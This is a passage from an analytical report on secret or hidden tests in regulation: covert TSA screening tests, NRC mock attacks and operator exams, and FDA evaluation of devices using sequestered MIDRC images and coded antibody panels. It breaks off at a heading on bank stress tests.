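Covert tests are easy to spoil by warning the people being tested. The inspector general reported in 2006 that managers at San Francisco's airport, from both the TSA and the private screening company Covenant Aviation Security, had warned screeners about undercover testers in 2003 and 2004. Staff had followed the testers on surveillance cameras and passed on their descriptions. In April 2006 an office at TSA headquarters emailed airport security directors about possible tests around the country and described the people involved. TSA head Kip Hawley later told Congress that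 the agency had quickly recalled the message and that its author had not meant to help anyone cheat.

If a checkpoint is warned about a covert test, passing it means almost nothing, whatever the intention behind the warning. A baggage scanner test can still be meaningful when the manufacturer knows the explosives, the required detection rate and even the suitcases. Officials who run covert tests therefore have a better reason than those who test scanners to keep the items completely secret, at least until the test is over. They also have to keep the secret from colleagues who share an interest in a good score.

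### Why manufacturers accept the system, and who is left out

GAO's 2011 interviews are the best evidence of the manufacturers' attitude. GAO reported complaints about late data, unanswered questions and changes to the timetable, but none about biased testers or wrong verdicts. The six companies had a reason to be tactful, since they were competing for TSA contracts worth an estimated $256 million. Still, they did criticise the TSA's communication, so they might also have complained about the test if they had thought it unfair.

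The chance to practise probably did more than access to the standard to make manufacturers accept the test. A company that has worked with the real explosives and taken a mock exam has a good idea of its score beforehand, so failing the official test is unlikely to be a complete surprise. The prospect of sales helped too. GAO estimated that the TSA had spent about $2.1 billion on buying, installing and maintaining the baggage scanners in use in 2018, and buyers in other countries also treat TSA certification as a mark of quality.

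None of this reassures the public very much. The public learned of the TSA's old settings and worn equipment because government auditors and investigators could read the secret material and publish at least part of what they found.

The system works much worse for a firm without clearances. The firm can read that its scanner must process 450 bags an hour, but not which explosives it must find, or how much of each. To get clearance, a company generally needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, which is hard to arrange before it has a promising product. Aviation Security International found that many manufacturers did not know what the detection standards were. Firms outside the United States had a further disadvantage, because American officials could not share all their information about new threats even with trusted governments.

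Some measures reduce this difficulty. The FAA would test a device that met only part of the standard and vouch for its performance, so that a small firm could look for partners to build a complete system. DHS sets aside research money for small American businesses. The TSA has also let outside laboratories do some testing, partly to attract new suppliers, but it had not assessed whether this worked, according to GAO's *TSA Acquisitions*.

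Nobody seems to know how many products the secrecy has prevented. The FAA concluded in 1998 that its criteria would cost small businesses very little, mainly for obtaining the restricted text. It admitted that it could not determine how many small firms were in the market or might want to enter it. Its estimate also left out any sales lost by firms that could not get the text.

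## Nuclear power: mock attacks and operator examinations kept secret until used

Most safety oversight of American nuclear plants is public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, posts each plant's performance figures and inspection findings online. It also ranks every reactor once a year and holds meetings about the results. For 2025 it put 90 reactors in the top category and five in the second, according to NucNet. Secrecy applies to how well a plant could fight off an armed attack and, for a limited time, to the examinations that reactor operators must pass.

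### The attackers a plant must be able to defeat

The standard for plant security is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's guards, barriers and alarms must be able to stop. According to the NRC, it has been part of federal regulations since 1979. The published text is general, but the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, has published a fuller description. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, perhaps helped by a plant employee, and bombs carried by land vehicles or boats.

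The specific details of the design basis threat are restricted. When the NRC proposed a revision in *Design Basis Threat* (2005), it limited distribution of the accompanying guidance because the documents contained safeguards or classified information. Plant staff with the right approvals can read the details and build the site's defence plan around them.

Some limits on the threat are also public. Owners need not defend against an enemy state. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), this rule dates from the 1960s, when some people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after September 11, 2001, but never required defences against jets or drones, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned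 Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules.

Plant owners can also influence the standard. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined how the NRC revised the threat that plants must defend against after September 11. The NRC's threat assessors had asked the industry for its views before settling their recommendations, then dropped or softened some of the features it objected to. *GAO Report*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the auditors' concern that the NRC appeared to have relied on what the industry "considered feasible to defend against". Danielle Brian, who ran the group, called the industry's influence inappropriate in testimony to Congress.

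NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of intelligence explained the changes. Outsiders cannot check this because the drafts are secret. Feasibility is a reasonable consideration, since no private guard force can be expected to defeat an army. But the commissioners can weigh it openly after they have seen an independent estimate of the threat. If the assessors have already lowered the estimate, the commissioners may not know what they are giving up.

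According to GAO, the NRC later changed its procedure so that its threat assessors now give senior managers an initial assessment before the agency collects the industry's views, and a different branch evaluates those views first. GAO also recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what to include in the threat.

Brian gave another reason to doubt that the standard is based only on the danger. Two privately owned factories that make fuel for the Navy hold the same kind of highly enriched uranium as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Responding to a later GAO report in 2007, Brian said that the factories were protecting against about half as many attackers as those sites, and against less lethal weapons.

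### How the NRC stages a mock attack

Federal law requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years with a mock attack, known as a force-on-force exercise. The attackers and guards carry weapons that fire blanks, and laser equipment records the hits. A second shift of guards stays out of the exercise and continues to protect the plant.

The mock attack cannot be a surprise. According to a background paper that NRC staff wrote for the commissioners in early 2026, inspectors first spend a planning week at the plant, where they tour the site, read the defence plan and use a model to run through possible attacks. Serving members of the military's special operations forces help them write scenarios aimed at possible weak points. Each scenario has a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage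 to the reactor core or the spent fuel.

The inspectors give the scenarios to the mock attackers, who turn them into detailed plans. The inspectors approve the plans and pass them to the plant's exercise organisers, who prepare a schedule of events and instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise. The organisers have two weeks for this, or three from 2027, and can object during that time that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design basis threat.

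This right is much stronger than the mushroom firm's, because the plant can dispute an item before anyone scores it. The plant can object only because its staff have read the same secret description of the attackers as the inspectors. But this also means that some employees know the plan of attack before the guards face it.

During the exercise week, the attackers try to reach the target set and simulate its destruction. Afterwards the plant reviews its performance, and the inspectors judge both the defence and the review. The plant must enter any weakness into its system for tracking and correcting problems. If necessary, it puts temporary protection in place while it works on a permanent repair.

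The NRC sends Congress two versions of its annual results, one of them public. The latest public version, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covers 2025. The agency carried out 18 inspections that year, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory, and completed 33 exercises. It cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of the government shutdown.

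| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" the rest | 1 |
| Ineffective | The defence plan failed to protect the target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for a verdict | 0 |

Guards can stop the attackers and still receive an indeterminate result if they used tactics that were not in the plan or that contradicted their training. The NRC wants to know whether the plan works, and it may not learn much about that when guards win by improvising.

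The public version does not identify the plants with marginal or ineffective exercises or describe what went wrong. It does show that the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 and rated every one "Green", its lowest level of significance for an inspection finding. These ratings are puzzling because in each exercise the plant had failed to protect equipment whose loss could damage the core. There may be a good explanation, such as a flaw that was easy to correct, but the details are in a restricted annex.

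Plants did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, according to Lyman, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The NRC ended the programme under industry pressure in the summer of 1998 but soon revived it. It suspended the exercises again after September 11 and began a redesigned series in November 2004.

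Guards have probably improved since then. NRC staff, who have seen two decades of exercises, have found fewer weaknesses over time. But the failure rate also depends on the attackers, and the public cannot see how many there were, how skilfully they fought or how difficult a route the inspectors chose. The fall in failures from 27 of 57 plants to two of 33 exercises is therefore weak evidence of how much the guards have improved.

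### Guards who saw the plan

Leaked information about a mock attack at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee shows how easily such a test can lose its value. Workers at Y-12 store enriched uranium and take apart nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owns the site and runs its own exercises, so the mock attack was not an NRC test.

On June 26, 2003, the site staged four mock attacks to collect realistic data for its security plan. The guards won all four, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The site's manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reported that two guards had seen the simulations of all four scenarios shortly before the test. The inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable".

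Guards also told the investigators about similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* reports that in earlier tests they had known which building and wall the attackers would approach, what the target was, and whether there would be a diversion. *Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills* (2004) adds that managers had replaced less prepared guards with their best ones. The department may therefore have spent years planning its defences around inflated results.

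The 2003 leak came to light because the manager could compare the result with an independent prediction from the simulations. If the guards had deliberately lost one or two of the battles, the comparison would have raised less suspicion.

Test information leaked at the site again nine years later. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists broke into Y-12 and reached the building where it stores its uranium. The Energy Department sent inspectors to examine the guard force, partly through a written test of the guards' knowledge. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, who had also led the investigation of the 2003 exercise, found in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) that the guards had obtained the test in advance.

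The government had sent the test to the site's main contractor in an encrypted email. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The email included no specific instruction to keep the test secret, but the document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, which Friedman did not find credible. The inspectors had to postpone and rewrite the test.

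Encryption protected the test only on its way to the contractor. The sender still had to decide who needed to read it, tell them what they could do with it, and keep it from anyone who would take the test.

### Who plays the attackers

The guard company at Y-12 was part of Wackenhut, according to Oak Ridge Today. Later in 2004, when the NRC was preparing its redesigned exercises, the Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for the country's nuclear plants. Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of those plants, so its attackers would often be testing their own colleagues, and the company could lose a contract if the guards did badly. It also had a conflict of interest at plants guarded by competitors, where it could gain business if its attackers won.

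That does not prove that any attacker held back, and the NRC never relied on the attackers alone for a fair test. Since 2005, federal law has required the agency to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. In a 2026 paper, NRC staff listed three main safeguards: the agency uses attackers who are independent of the plant, provides standard laser equipment, and writes the scenarios itself with little involvement from the owner.

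The industry still manages both teams of attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra jointly run the other. In 2019 the commissioners allowed owners to set up more teams, subject to the NRC's approval. Inspectors and military advisers watch the attackers prepare, so they should notice an obviously weak attack. They would find it harder to tell that a trained attacker was moving a little too slowly, and neither the guards nor their employer would have a reason to complain.

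### The 2026 changes

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. In February 2026 the agency's staff proposed several changes to the exercises. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) explained them to the commissioners.

The first change was to let a plant write its own scenarios if it wished. The NRC would still choose the targets, the routes of attack and the features of the threat to test, and it would have to approve the finished scenario. King estimated that this would take 32 hours of inspectors' time, compared with 96 if the NRC wrote the scenarios. The plant knows its buildings well and might suggest conditions nobody had tried, but it also has a motive to avoid the conditions that worry it most. King acknowledged that the quality of scenarios could vary between plants and that people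 might question the independence of the tests.

King also wanted to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. The labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and led to disputes over scenarios during planning. Losing an exercise would no longer be a violation by itself, although plants would still have to correct the weaknesses it revealed. People may well be more honest about their mistakes when they don't face an official penalty. But the NRC would also have to change its annual report to Congress, because there would be no formal outcomes to count. The public would no longer learn how many exercises plants had failed, which is one of the few things it can learn about them.

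Staff also planned to limit how difficult an exercise could be. The industry would develop a scoring system that capped the number of threat features in any one scenario, and the NRC would evaluate the system. Inspectors would stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings that no guard watches. King argued that artificial exercises produce misleading results. But a plant that knows what an exercise will leave out has less reason to prepare for those threats, and real attackers do not face the same limits.

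In early April, the commissioners approved the plant-written scenarios and the end of the old labels, and went further than their staff had proposed. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will stop running mock attacks after the cycle that ends in 2028 and will instead watch a single exercise run by each plant. Until then, it will run one exercise per inspection and observe another run by the plant. King had recommended two exercises per inspection because a single one can end quickly or test only one narrow route.

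The NRC's staff noted in the February paper that the three safeguards against conflicts of interest do not apply when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. After 2028, all exercises would be of this kind. The commissioners told the staff to write a transition plan by June 2028 and to deal with any unintended effects of giving up the NRC's laser equipment and the current teams of attackers. The plan could include new safeguards, but the commissioners made their decision before anyone had designed them.

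Lyman called the future exercises "akin to a professional wrestling match" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), and argued that they would violate the duty Congress gave the NRC. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defended the decision, saying that security inspections would keep their basic goals with about half the resources and that the NRC would still review and approve the scenarios. The wrestling comparison is too harsh for the exercises up to 2028, in which the NRC still picks the targets and routes. It is a fairer warning about later exercises, since a plant that writes the plan, supplies the attackers and runs the exercise could arrange to win.

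In June, the NRC proposed further changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The design basis threat would remain the standard, but plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders and would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually. If the commissioners agreed, plants could rely entirely on police or other outside forces.

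The proposal would also make a less visible change to what the guards have to prevent. At present they must stop attackers from seriously damaging the core or sabotaging the spent fuel. Under the proposal, an owner could choose to show instead that an attack would not release more than a set dose of radiation, an option that would suit new kinds of reactor without a conventional core. Lyman objected in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that this would permit attacks causing a larger release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant could then pass a mock attack that it would fail under the current rule, even with the same guards and attackers.

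The security rule was evidently not yet final by late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, gHale (2026) described a different rule, on test data for new reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order.

### Examinations that become public after use

The NRC also licenses reactor operators. Candidates take a written examination and practical tests, some in a control room simulator. A plant can write the examination itself, subject to the NRC's approval, or have the agency write it. King cited this choice as a precedent for letting plants write attack scenarios.

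Before the examination, staff who have seen the questions sign a security agreement and may not teach the candidates who will take it. Federal rules also forbid candidates and plants from doing anything that would compromise the examination. Examination writers may reuse only a limited number of questions from recent papers, so memorising old ones gives candidates little help.

After the examination, the plant can send the NRC its objections to particular questions, with supporting technical documents. If a multiple-choice question has two correct answers, the examiners normally accept both, a correction known as rekeying. They delete the question if the two answers contradict each other, if three or more answers are correct, or if none is. They then grade the papers with the corrected key. The NRC publishes the examination, the plant's comments and its decision on each comment, sometimes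 after a delay.

These corrections can change who passes. The written exam for reactor operators has traditionally had 75 questions and a pass mark of 80%, so a candidate needs 60 correct answers. A candidate with 59 fails with 78.7%, but would pass with 60 out of 75 if the examiners changed the answer key to accept one of the candidate's wrong answers. If they deleted that question instead, the score would be 59 out of 74, or 79.7%, which is still a fail. A candidate who had passed with exactly 60 would drop to the same score, and fail, if the examiners deleted a question that the candidate had answered correctly.

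Plants, like other tested firms, have little reason to complain that a question was too easy, so the examiners must look for easy questions themselves. But when a plant contests a question, it has to argue from technical documents, and anyone can later read both the argument and the examiners' reply. The public record would therefore show if an examiner gave in too readily or defended a bad question out of pride.

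A candidate who fails can ask the NRC to review the grading and can request a hearing before one of its licensing boards. In either case, the candidate can identify the disputed question and explain why the official answer is wrong. A plant can argue with the inspectors about a mock attack, but it cannot ask outside experts who lack clearance to judge the dispute, or show the public that it was right.

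The NRC can be open about old examinations because a used question is rarely dangerous, and a future candidate who studies it may learn something useful about the reactor. But the plan of a successful mock attack shows a real attacker which equipment to destroy and how to reach it, and much of that information stays accurate as long as the plant keeps the same buildings. Similarly, some retired AI test items are safe to publish, while others could still help someone cause harm.

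## Medical devices: hidden patient data and coded samples

Medical device makers usually test their own products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether devices may go on sale, publishes guidance on how to design a study. The maker gathers the patients or images, runs the study and submits the results. The FDA seldom relies on a test whose contents the maker has never seen. It did so in 2020, when government laboratories evaluated COVID-19 antibody tests on blood samples that the makers never handled. That same year, three medical societies began building a collection of hospital images, part of which they keep hidden for checking AI software.

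The makers' own studies can leave large gaps in the evidence. Many devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis that found only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improved patients' health. The others may still have passed accuracy tests, such as how many tumours the software finds, but showing that patients do better as a result takes a longer and more expensive study.

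### Hiding images from a company's own programmers

Some radiology software marks spots on a scan that a doctor should look at again, such as possible polyps in the colon or nodules in the lung. The FDA's 2022 guidance on this software recommends that makers test it on images kept apart from those they trained it on. It also recommends that they settle the correct answers and the scoring method before testing starts. Doctors who decide the correct answers should not also take part in the study of how well doctors perform with the software.

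Good medical images are hard to get, so a company may want to reuse its test images. Suppose it tests its software on 500 scans, learns that the program misses small nodules, and improves it. If it tests the new version on the same 500 scans, a better score may mean only that the programmers fixed the mistakes they knew about. The FDA discourages reusing test images, but will consider it if the company can show that the reuse does not bias the result too much.

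It recommends several precautions. The company should draw its test images at random from a larger, growing collection, so that each version of the software is tested on a partly different set. It should set a small limit on how often it uses any one image, and retire images from outdated equipment. Only the staff who prepare the regulatory application should have access to the images, and the programmers should see only summary results. The company should also log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

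The log should include results that the company never sent to the FDA. Otherwise, the company could test ten versions on the same images and submit only the best score, and the FDA couldn't tell that the score was partly luck.

The FDA also asks companies to report separate scores for reused and new images. If the software does much better on the reused ones, the programmers have probably tuned it to them, even if they didn't mean to. Each group is smaller than the full test, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

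This arrangement hides the test from the programmers but not from the company. If the score looks wrong, someone on the regulatory team can open the images and check whether a doctor labelled one incorrectly, which the mushroom firm could not do. But the FDA has to trust the company to enforce the separation and keep an honest log. The precautions are also only recommendations, so a company may propose another approach.

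### A hidden fifth of the patients

An outside custodian removes much of that need for trust. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), hosted at the University of Chicago, collects X-rays and other scans from many hospitals. Three American societies of radiologists and medical physicists set it up in August 2020 with federal money, at first to help researchers build AI for COVID-19. It publicly releases about 80% of its patients' images and withholds the rest.

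*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) explains how the centre divides each new batch of images between an open set and a hidden set. Its software first checks whether a patient is already in the collection and, if so, puts the new images in the same set as the old ones. Otherwise a developer could train on one X-ray of a patient and be tested on another of the same patient. The software then sorts the remaining patients into groups with the same hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, it randomly assigns about four in five patients to the open set and the rest to the hidden set.

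The researchers tried the method on a batch of 5,000 patients and repeated the split 2,000 times. They left out hospital as a factor because the batch represented one from a single site. The open and hidden sets both closely matched the original patients, and for most characteristics they matched better than sets from an ordinary random split. White patients, for example, were 51.4% of the batch, and on average 51.2% of the open set and 51.8% of the hidden one.

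The method did not help with the rarest patients. The six characteristics allow 9,072 combinations, far more than there were patients, and when only one patient has a given combination, the software can only assign that patient by chance. The batch had 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so about three would be in the hidden set, too few to judge whether the software being tested works for this group. The numbers grow as more batches arrive, but a group that is rare in every batch stays rare in the whole collection.

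#### What the developer sends and gets back

A developer cannot download the hidden images. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* describes the intended procedure. The developer sends the centre a finished program and specifies its medical task and intended patients. The centre runs the program on suitable hidden cases in an isolated computer system, then reports the results to the developer and the FDA.

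According to Baughan and colleagues, the developer gets only summary results and never learns how the program did on a particular case. Kinahan's example of a report is a single number, an AUC of 0.82. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

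A developer with a poor result could not tell from this figure which patients caused it. But the developer could try to reproduce the result on the open set, as the mushroom firm could with its own photographs. The open set is about four times as large as the hidden one and was deliberately matched to it. The centre has also published its software for splitting the data.

The FDA seems to have made little use of the hidden set so far. Some of its scientists helped write the 2023 paper, and MIDRC (2023) advertised the set as "lowering the barrier to AI validation for FDA submissions". But the paper says that the set could speed up the introduction of new software if regulators accept it. In April 2025, *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) still described the hidden cases as reserved for future use in FDA approvals. Kinahan's slides, with figures from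 February 2025, include the report to the FDA as a step but name no device that has gone through it. The FDA is also to develop scientific methods for a newer federal project for exchanging medical images, run by the research agency ARPA-H.

#### A competition on unseen X-rays

The centre has run hidden tests as competitions. Armato and colleagues describe one from 2023, in which programs rated how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on a chest X-ray, from 0 to 24. Participants received 2,079 rated X-rays for training and could practise submitting a program on 12 more. The organisers then held a trial round on 197 hidden X-rays, with scores on a public leaderboard. For the final, they ran each program on 814 other hidden X-rays and gave out no scores until the competition had closed. Each team could enter at most three programs.

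Nine programs reached the final. The organisers compared their ratings with the official ones using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The best program scored 0.885.

The official ratings were uncertain. Three radiologists had rated every X-ray in the final, and the organisers used the median of their ratings. Agreement between the radiologists was only 0.68 to 0.74, so the "right" answer to many items was a matter of opinion. These figures don't show that the program reads X-rays better than a radiologist, because a median of three ratings is steadier than any one of them. A firm that receives only its total score cannot tell how many of its errors were on cases where the experts had disagreed.

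#### When the hidden patients are too similar

Sequestration stops a program from memorising the test, but the program can still learn a misleading pattern that appears in both the training and test sets. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) gives an example from a widely used public collection of medical images. In 80% of the collection's cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest tube, a common treatment. A program trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis, and raise false alarms over people who have tubes for other reasons.

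If a custodian had hidden a random fifth of that collection, about 80% of the hidden cases would also have had tubes, and the program would have passed. Matching the two sets more carefully would have preserved the flaw.

MIDRC has a similar limitation. It splits each hospital's patients between its open and hidden sets, so a developer who trains on the open images is tested on patients from the same hospitals, and largely on the same scanners. This split is fair to the developer, but the results are weak evidence of how the software would perform at a hospital that has contributed no images. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* (2026) lists differences that can affect software for reading prostate scans, including scanner manufacturer, magnet strength and how common the disease is among the patients.

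A custodian can reduce the problem by choosing test cases that resemble the patients a device will meet. The organisers of the X-ray competition did this in part by matching the age, sex, race and ethnicity of their hidden patients to national figures for COVID-19 cases, to within 5%. They left out 256 usable X-rays to get the mix right, but set no conditions on the hospitals' locations or equipment. Baughan and colleagues also say that the centre will vary the mix of hidden patients to check whether programs work more widely. A stricter test would use images from hospitals that have none in the open set.

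### Antibody tests and a panel of 110 blood samples

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers could sell antibody tests after notifying the FDA, before the agency had authorised them. These tests check a person's blood for proteins that the immune system makes in response to an infection. The government then began checking the tests itself, mostly at the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research in Maryland. The FDA used the results to help decide which tests to authorise, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA publishes first validation results of COVID-19 serology tests*.

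The laboratory used a panel of coded samples, which are labeled with numbers instead of descriptions. Whoever prepared the panel knows what each sample contains, but the person running the test does not. According to the FDA, each panel had 30 positive samples from patients with a confirmed infection, and 80 negative samples, all collected before 2020. Ten of the negative samples came from people with HIV, to check whether their antibodies would cause false positives.

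The pass marks were public. In general, a test had to detect at least 90% of the positive samples and correctly identify at least 95% of the negative ones. A test that reported IgG and IgM antibodies separately had to reach 90% for IgG but only 70% for IgM, which usually fades sooner. On a panel of this size, a test could therefore miss up to three positives and give up to four false alarms and still pass.

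These are some of the results for tests that the FDA authorised:

| Test | Positives detected | 95% interval | Negatives cleared | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Architect | 27 of 30 | 74.4% to 96.5% | 80 of 80 | 95.4% to 100% |
| Access Bio CareStart | 30 of 30 | 88.7% to 100% | 78 of 80 | 91.3% to 99.3% |
| Biohit | 29 of 30 | 83.3% to 99.4% | 76 of 80 | 87.8% to 98.0% |
| Advaite, October 2020 | 26 of 30 | 70.3% to 94.7% | 79 of 80 | 93.3% to 99.8% |
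| Advaite, November 2020 | 28 of 30 | 78.7% to 98.2% | 79 of 80 | 93.3% to 99.8% |

#### How much 27 out of 30 proves

Abbott's test detected exactly 90% of the positive samples, but 30 samples are too few to show that it would detect 90% of positive samples in general. The FDA's interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the true rate, the range includes every value for which

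|0.90 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 30).

The square root is the typical amount by which chance moves the score, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At a true rate of 74.4%, the right-hand side is 15.6 percentage points, which is the distance from 74.4% to 90%. At any lower true rate, 27 detections would be too unlikely, so 74.4% is the lower limit. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 96.5%. A simpler formula, which puts the observed 90% under the square root in place of *p*, gives a range of 79% to 101%, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 100%.

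Luck could therefore easily decide whether a test passed. A test that really detects 90% of positive samples has about a 65% chance of finding at least 27 out of 30, so it would fail roughly one time in three. A test that really detects only 85% would pass roughly one time in three. The FDA said it chose the panel's size because samples were scarce. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within three percentage points would have required 387 positive samples, by the formula in the baggage scanner protocol.

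But the FDA also considered the makers' own data, and some tests got a second try. Advaite, Bio-Rad and Euroimmun each had a test that detected 26 of 30 positives, one fewer than required. Within five weeks the laboratory had run all three on another panel, and each detected 28. A second panel is a sensible way to settle a near miss without revealing the first, but repeated attempts also give a poor test more chances to pass. The FDA dealt with this by publishing both results and a combined figure, which for Advaite was 52 of 58, or 89.7%. The total is 58 rather than 60, presumably because two samples were in both panels.

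Even a test that passed comfortably could give many people wrong results. Suppose 1,000 people take the Access Bio test and 50 of them have had COVID-19. If the test performs as it did on the panel, it will detect all 50 and wrongly report antibodies in about 24 of the other 950, so only about two thirds of the positive results will be correct. The FDA published this calculation for each test, and its interval for Access Bio's share of correct positives was 35% to 88%.

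#### Open results from a closed panel

The public could learn far more about the antibody evaluation than about most restricted tests. According to CDC (2020), the FDA began posting results on June 4, 2020, for tests on which it had made a decision. For each test, the FDA gave the date, the production lot and the number of samples the test got right, along with data on individual samples.

The FDA also published the results of unsuccessful tests. Manufacturers had withdrawn some of these, and the FDA had removed others from its list. The label "removed" does not distinguish tests that the FDA had refused to authorise from tests whose makers had not applied in time, but anyone could look up the scores. Fierce Biotech reported that a test from the Beroni Group had detected 90% of the positives when either antibody counted, but only 30% when IgG alone counted. Every positive sample contained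 IgG, so the combined score had hidden a serious weakness.

The FDA also disclosed which samples were doubtful. Five of the 80 negatives, including sample C0063, had reacted in at least one of the Frederick laboratory's own checks, although the CDC's test had found them negative. Because only four false alarms were allowed, these five could have decided whether a test passed. Three of them came from people with HIV, and the FDA left that whole group out of the score if it seemed to be causing false alarms. A manufacturer whose test reacted to C0063 could at least point to the laboratory's own result.

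Such openness is easier with blood than with images. A manufacturer that knows which sample its test missed, and how much antibody the sample contained, still cannot practise on it without the blood, whereas an AI developer that obtains a hidden image or question can copy it and train on it indefinitely. The FDA could therefore publish details of results that MIDRC withholds even from the developer.

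Like the hidden images, the panel's samples were not typical of the people who would take the tests. The FDA warned that it had not chosen the samples at random and that their antibody levels might differ from those of ordinary patients. The samples were also frozen serum and plasma, whereas some rapid tests use a drop of blood from a finger. A rapid test could therefore do better in the laboratory than in a clinic.

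#### Coded tubes sent to the makers

For tests that look for the virus itself, the FDA instead sent manufacturers a reference panel with a tube of inactivated virus, some coded samples and standard instructions. The manufacturers first diluted the known virus to find the smallest amount their tests could detect. They then ran the coded samples to check that figure and to see whether their tests also reacted to MERS, a related virus. The FDA published the detection limits so that laboratories could compare products measured on the same material.

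The makers could see the method and repeat it, and the coded tubes made it harder to report a flattering result. But the makers ran the tests in their own laboratories, where a dishonest maker could test a tube many times before reporting an answer. At Frederick the government ran the tests itself, which prevented such cheating but gave the government much more work.

### Asking the FDA to think again

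A firm that disagrees with an FDA decision on its device can ask for a written summary of the reasons. FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2020) explains this right, which Congress created in 2012. The right covers what the law calls significant decisions, such as a finding that a new device is not substantially equivalent to an existing one. The summary must explain the scientific and regulatory grounds for the decision, list the published research and standards behind them, and show how the agency met its duty to ask for the least burdensome evidence.

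The FDA must also disclose any serious disagreement among its staff that affected the outcome, and how it was resolved. This is unusually helpful to the firm, which can learn that one of the agency's experts shared its doubts. The FDA generally doesn't need to redact the firm's copy, because any trade secrets in the summary belong to the firm. Other people must file a freedom of information request and would receive a version without those secrets.

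The firm then has 30 days from the decision to ask for a review by a more senior official, and the FDA must answer within 45 days of the request. If the firm wants to argue its case in person or by telephone, the FDA must schedule the meeting or call within 30 days of the request and decide within 30 days after it takes place. These limits do not apply if the agency refers the matter to outside experts. A firm that loses can appeal to the next level up, under the same deadlines.

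The FDA made the deadlines binding on itself in a 2019 rule. MedTech Dive reported that one commenter on the proposal called the appeal process a "fundamental mechanism" for understanding the agency's decisions. For other decisions, including warning letters and requests for more information, a firm has 60 days to seek a review, but it has no right to the written summary and the 45-day limit does not apply.

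A senior FDA official reviewing a subordinate's work may be reluctant to overrule it. The FDA also accepts petitions and, in some cases, holds hearings. Still, a quick internal review suits many disputes over tests, because a supervisor can correct a misread table or order another analysis without deciding who was to blame.

If the FDA ever refuses a device because of its score on MIDRC's hidden images, the agency would have to explain in its written summary how much that score mattered. The summary would not include the images, so the firm would still need someone at the centre to check them for wrong labels.

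The antibody test makers were in nearly the opposite position. Emergency authorisations are not among the significant decisions the FDA lists, so a manufacturer that was refused one apparently had no automatic right to a written summary. But it could see how its test had done on each sample and use those results when asking for a review.

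## Bank stress tests: firms that sued over models they could not see

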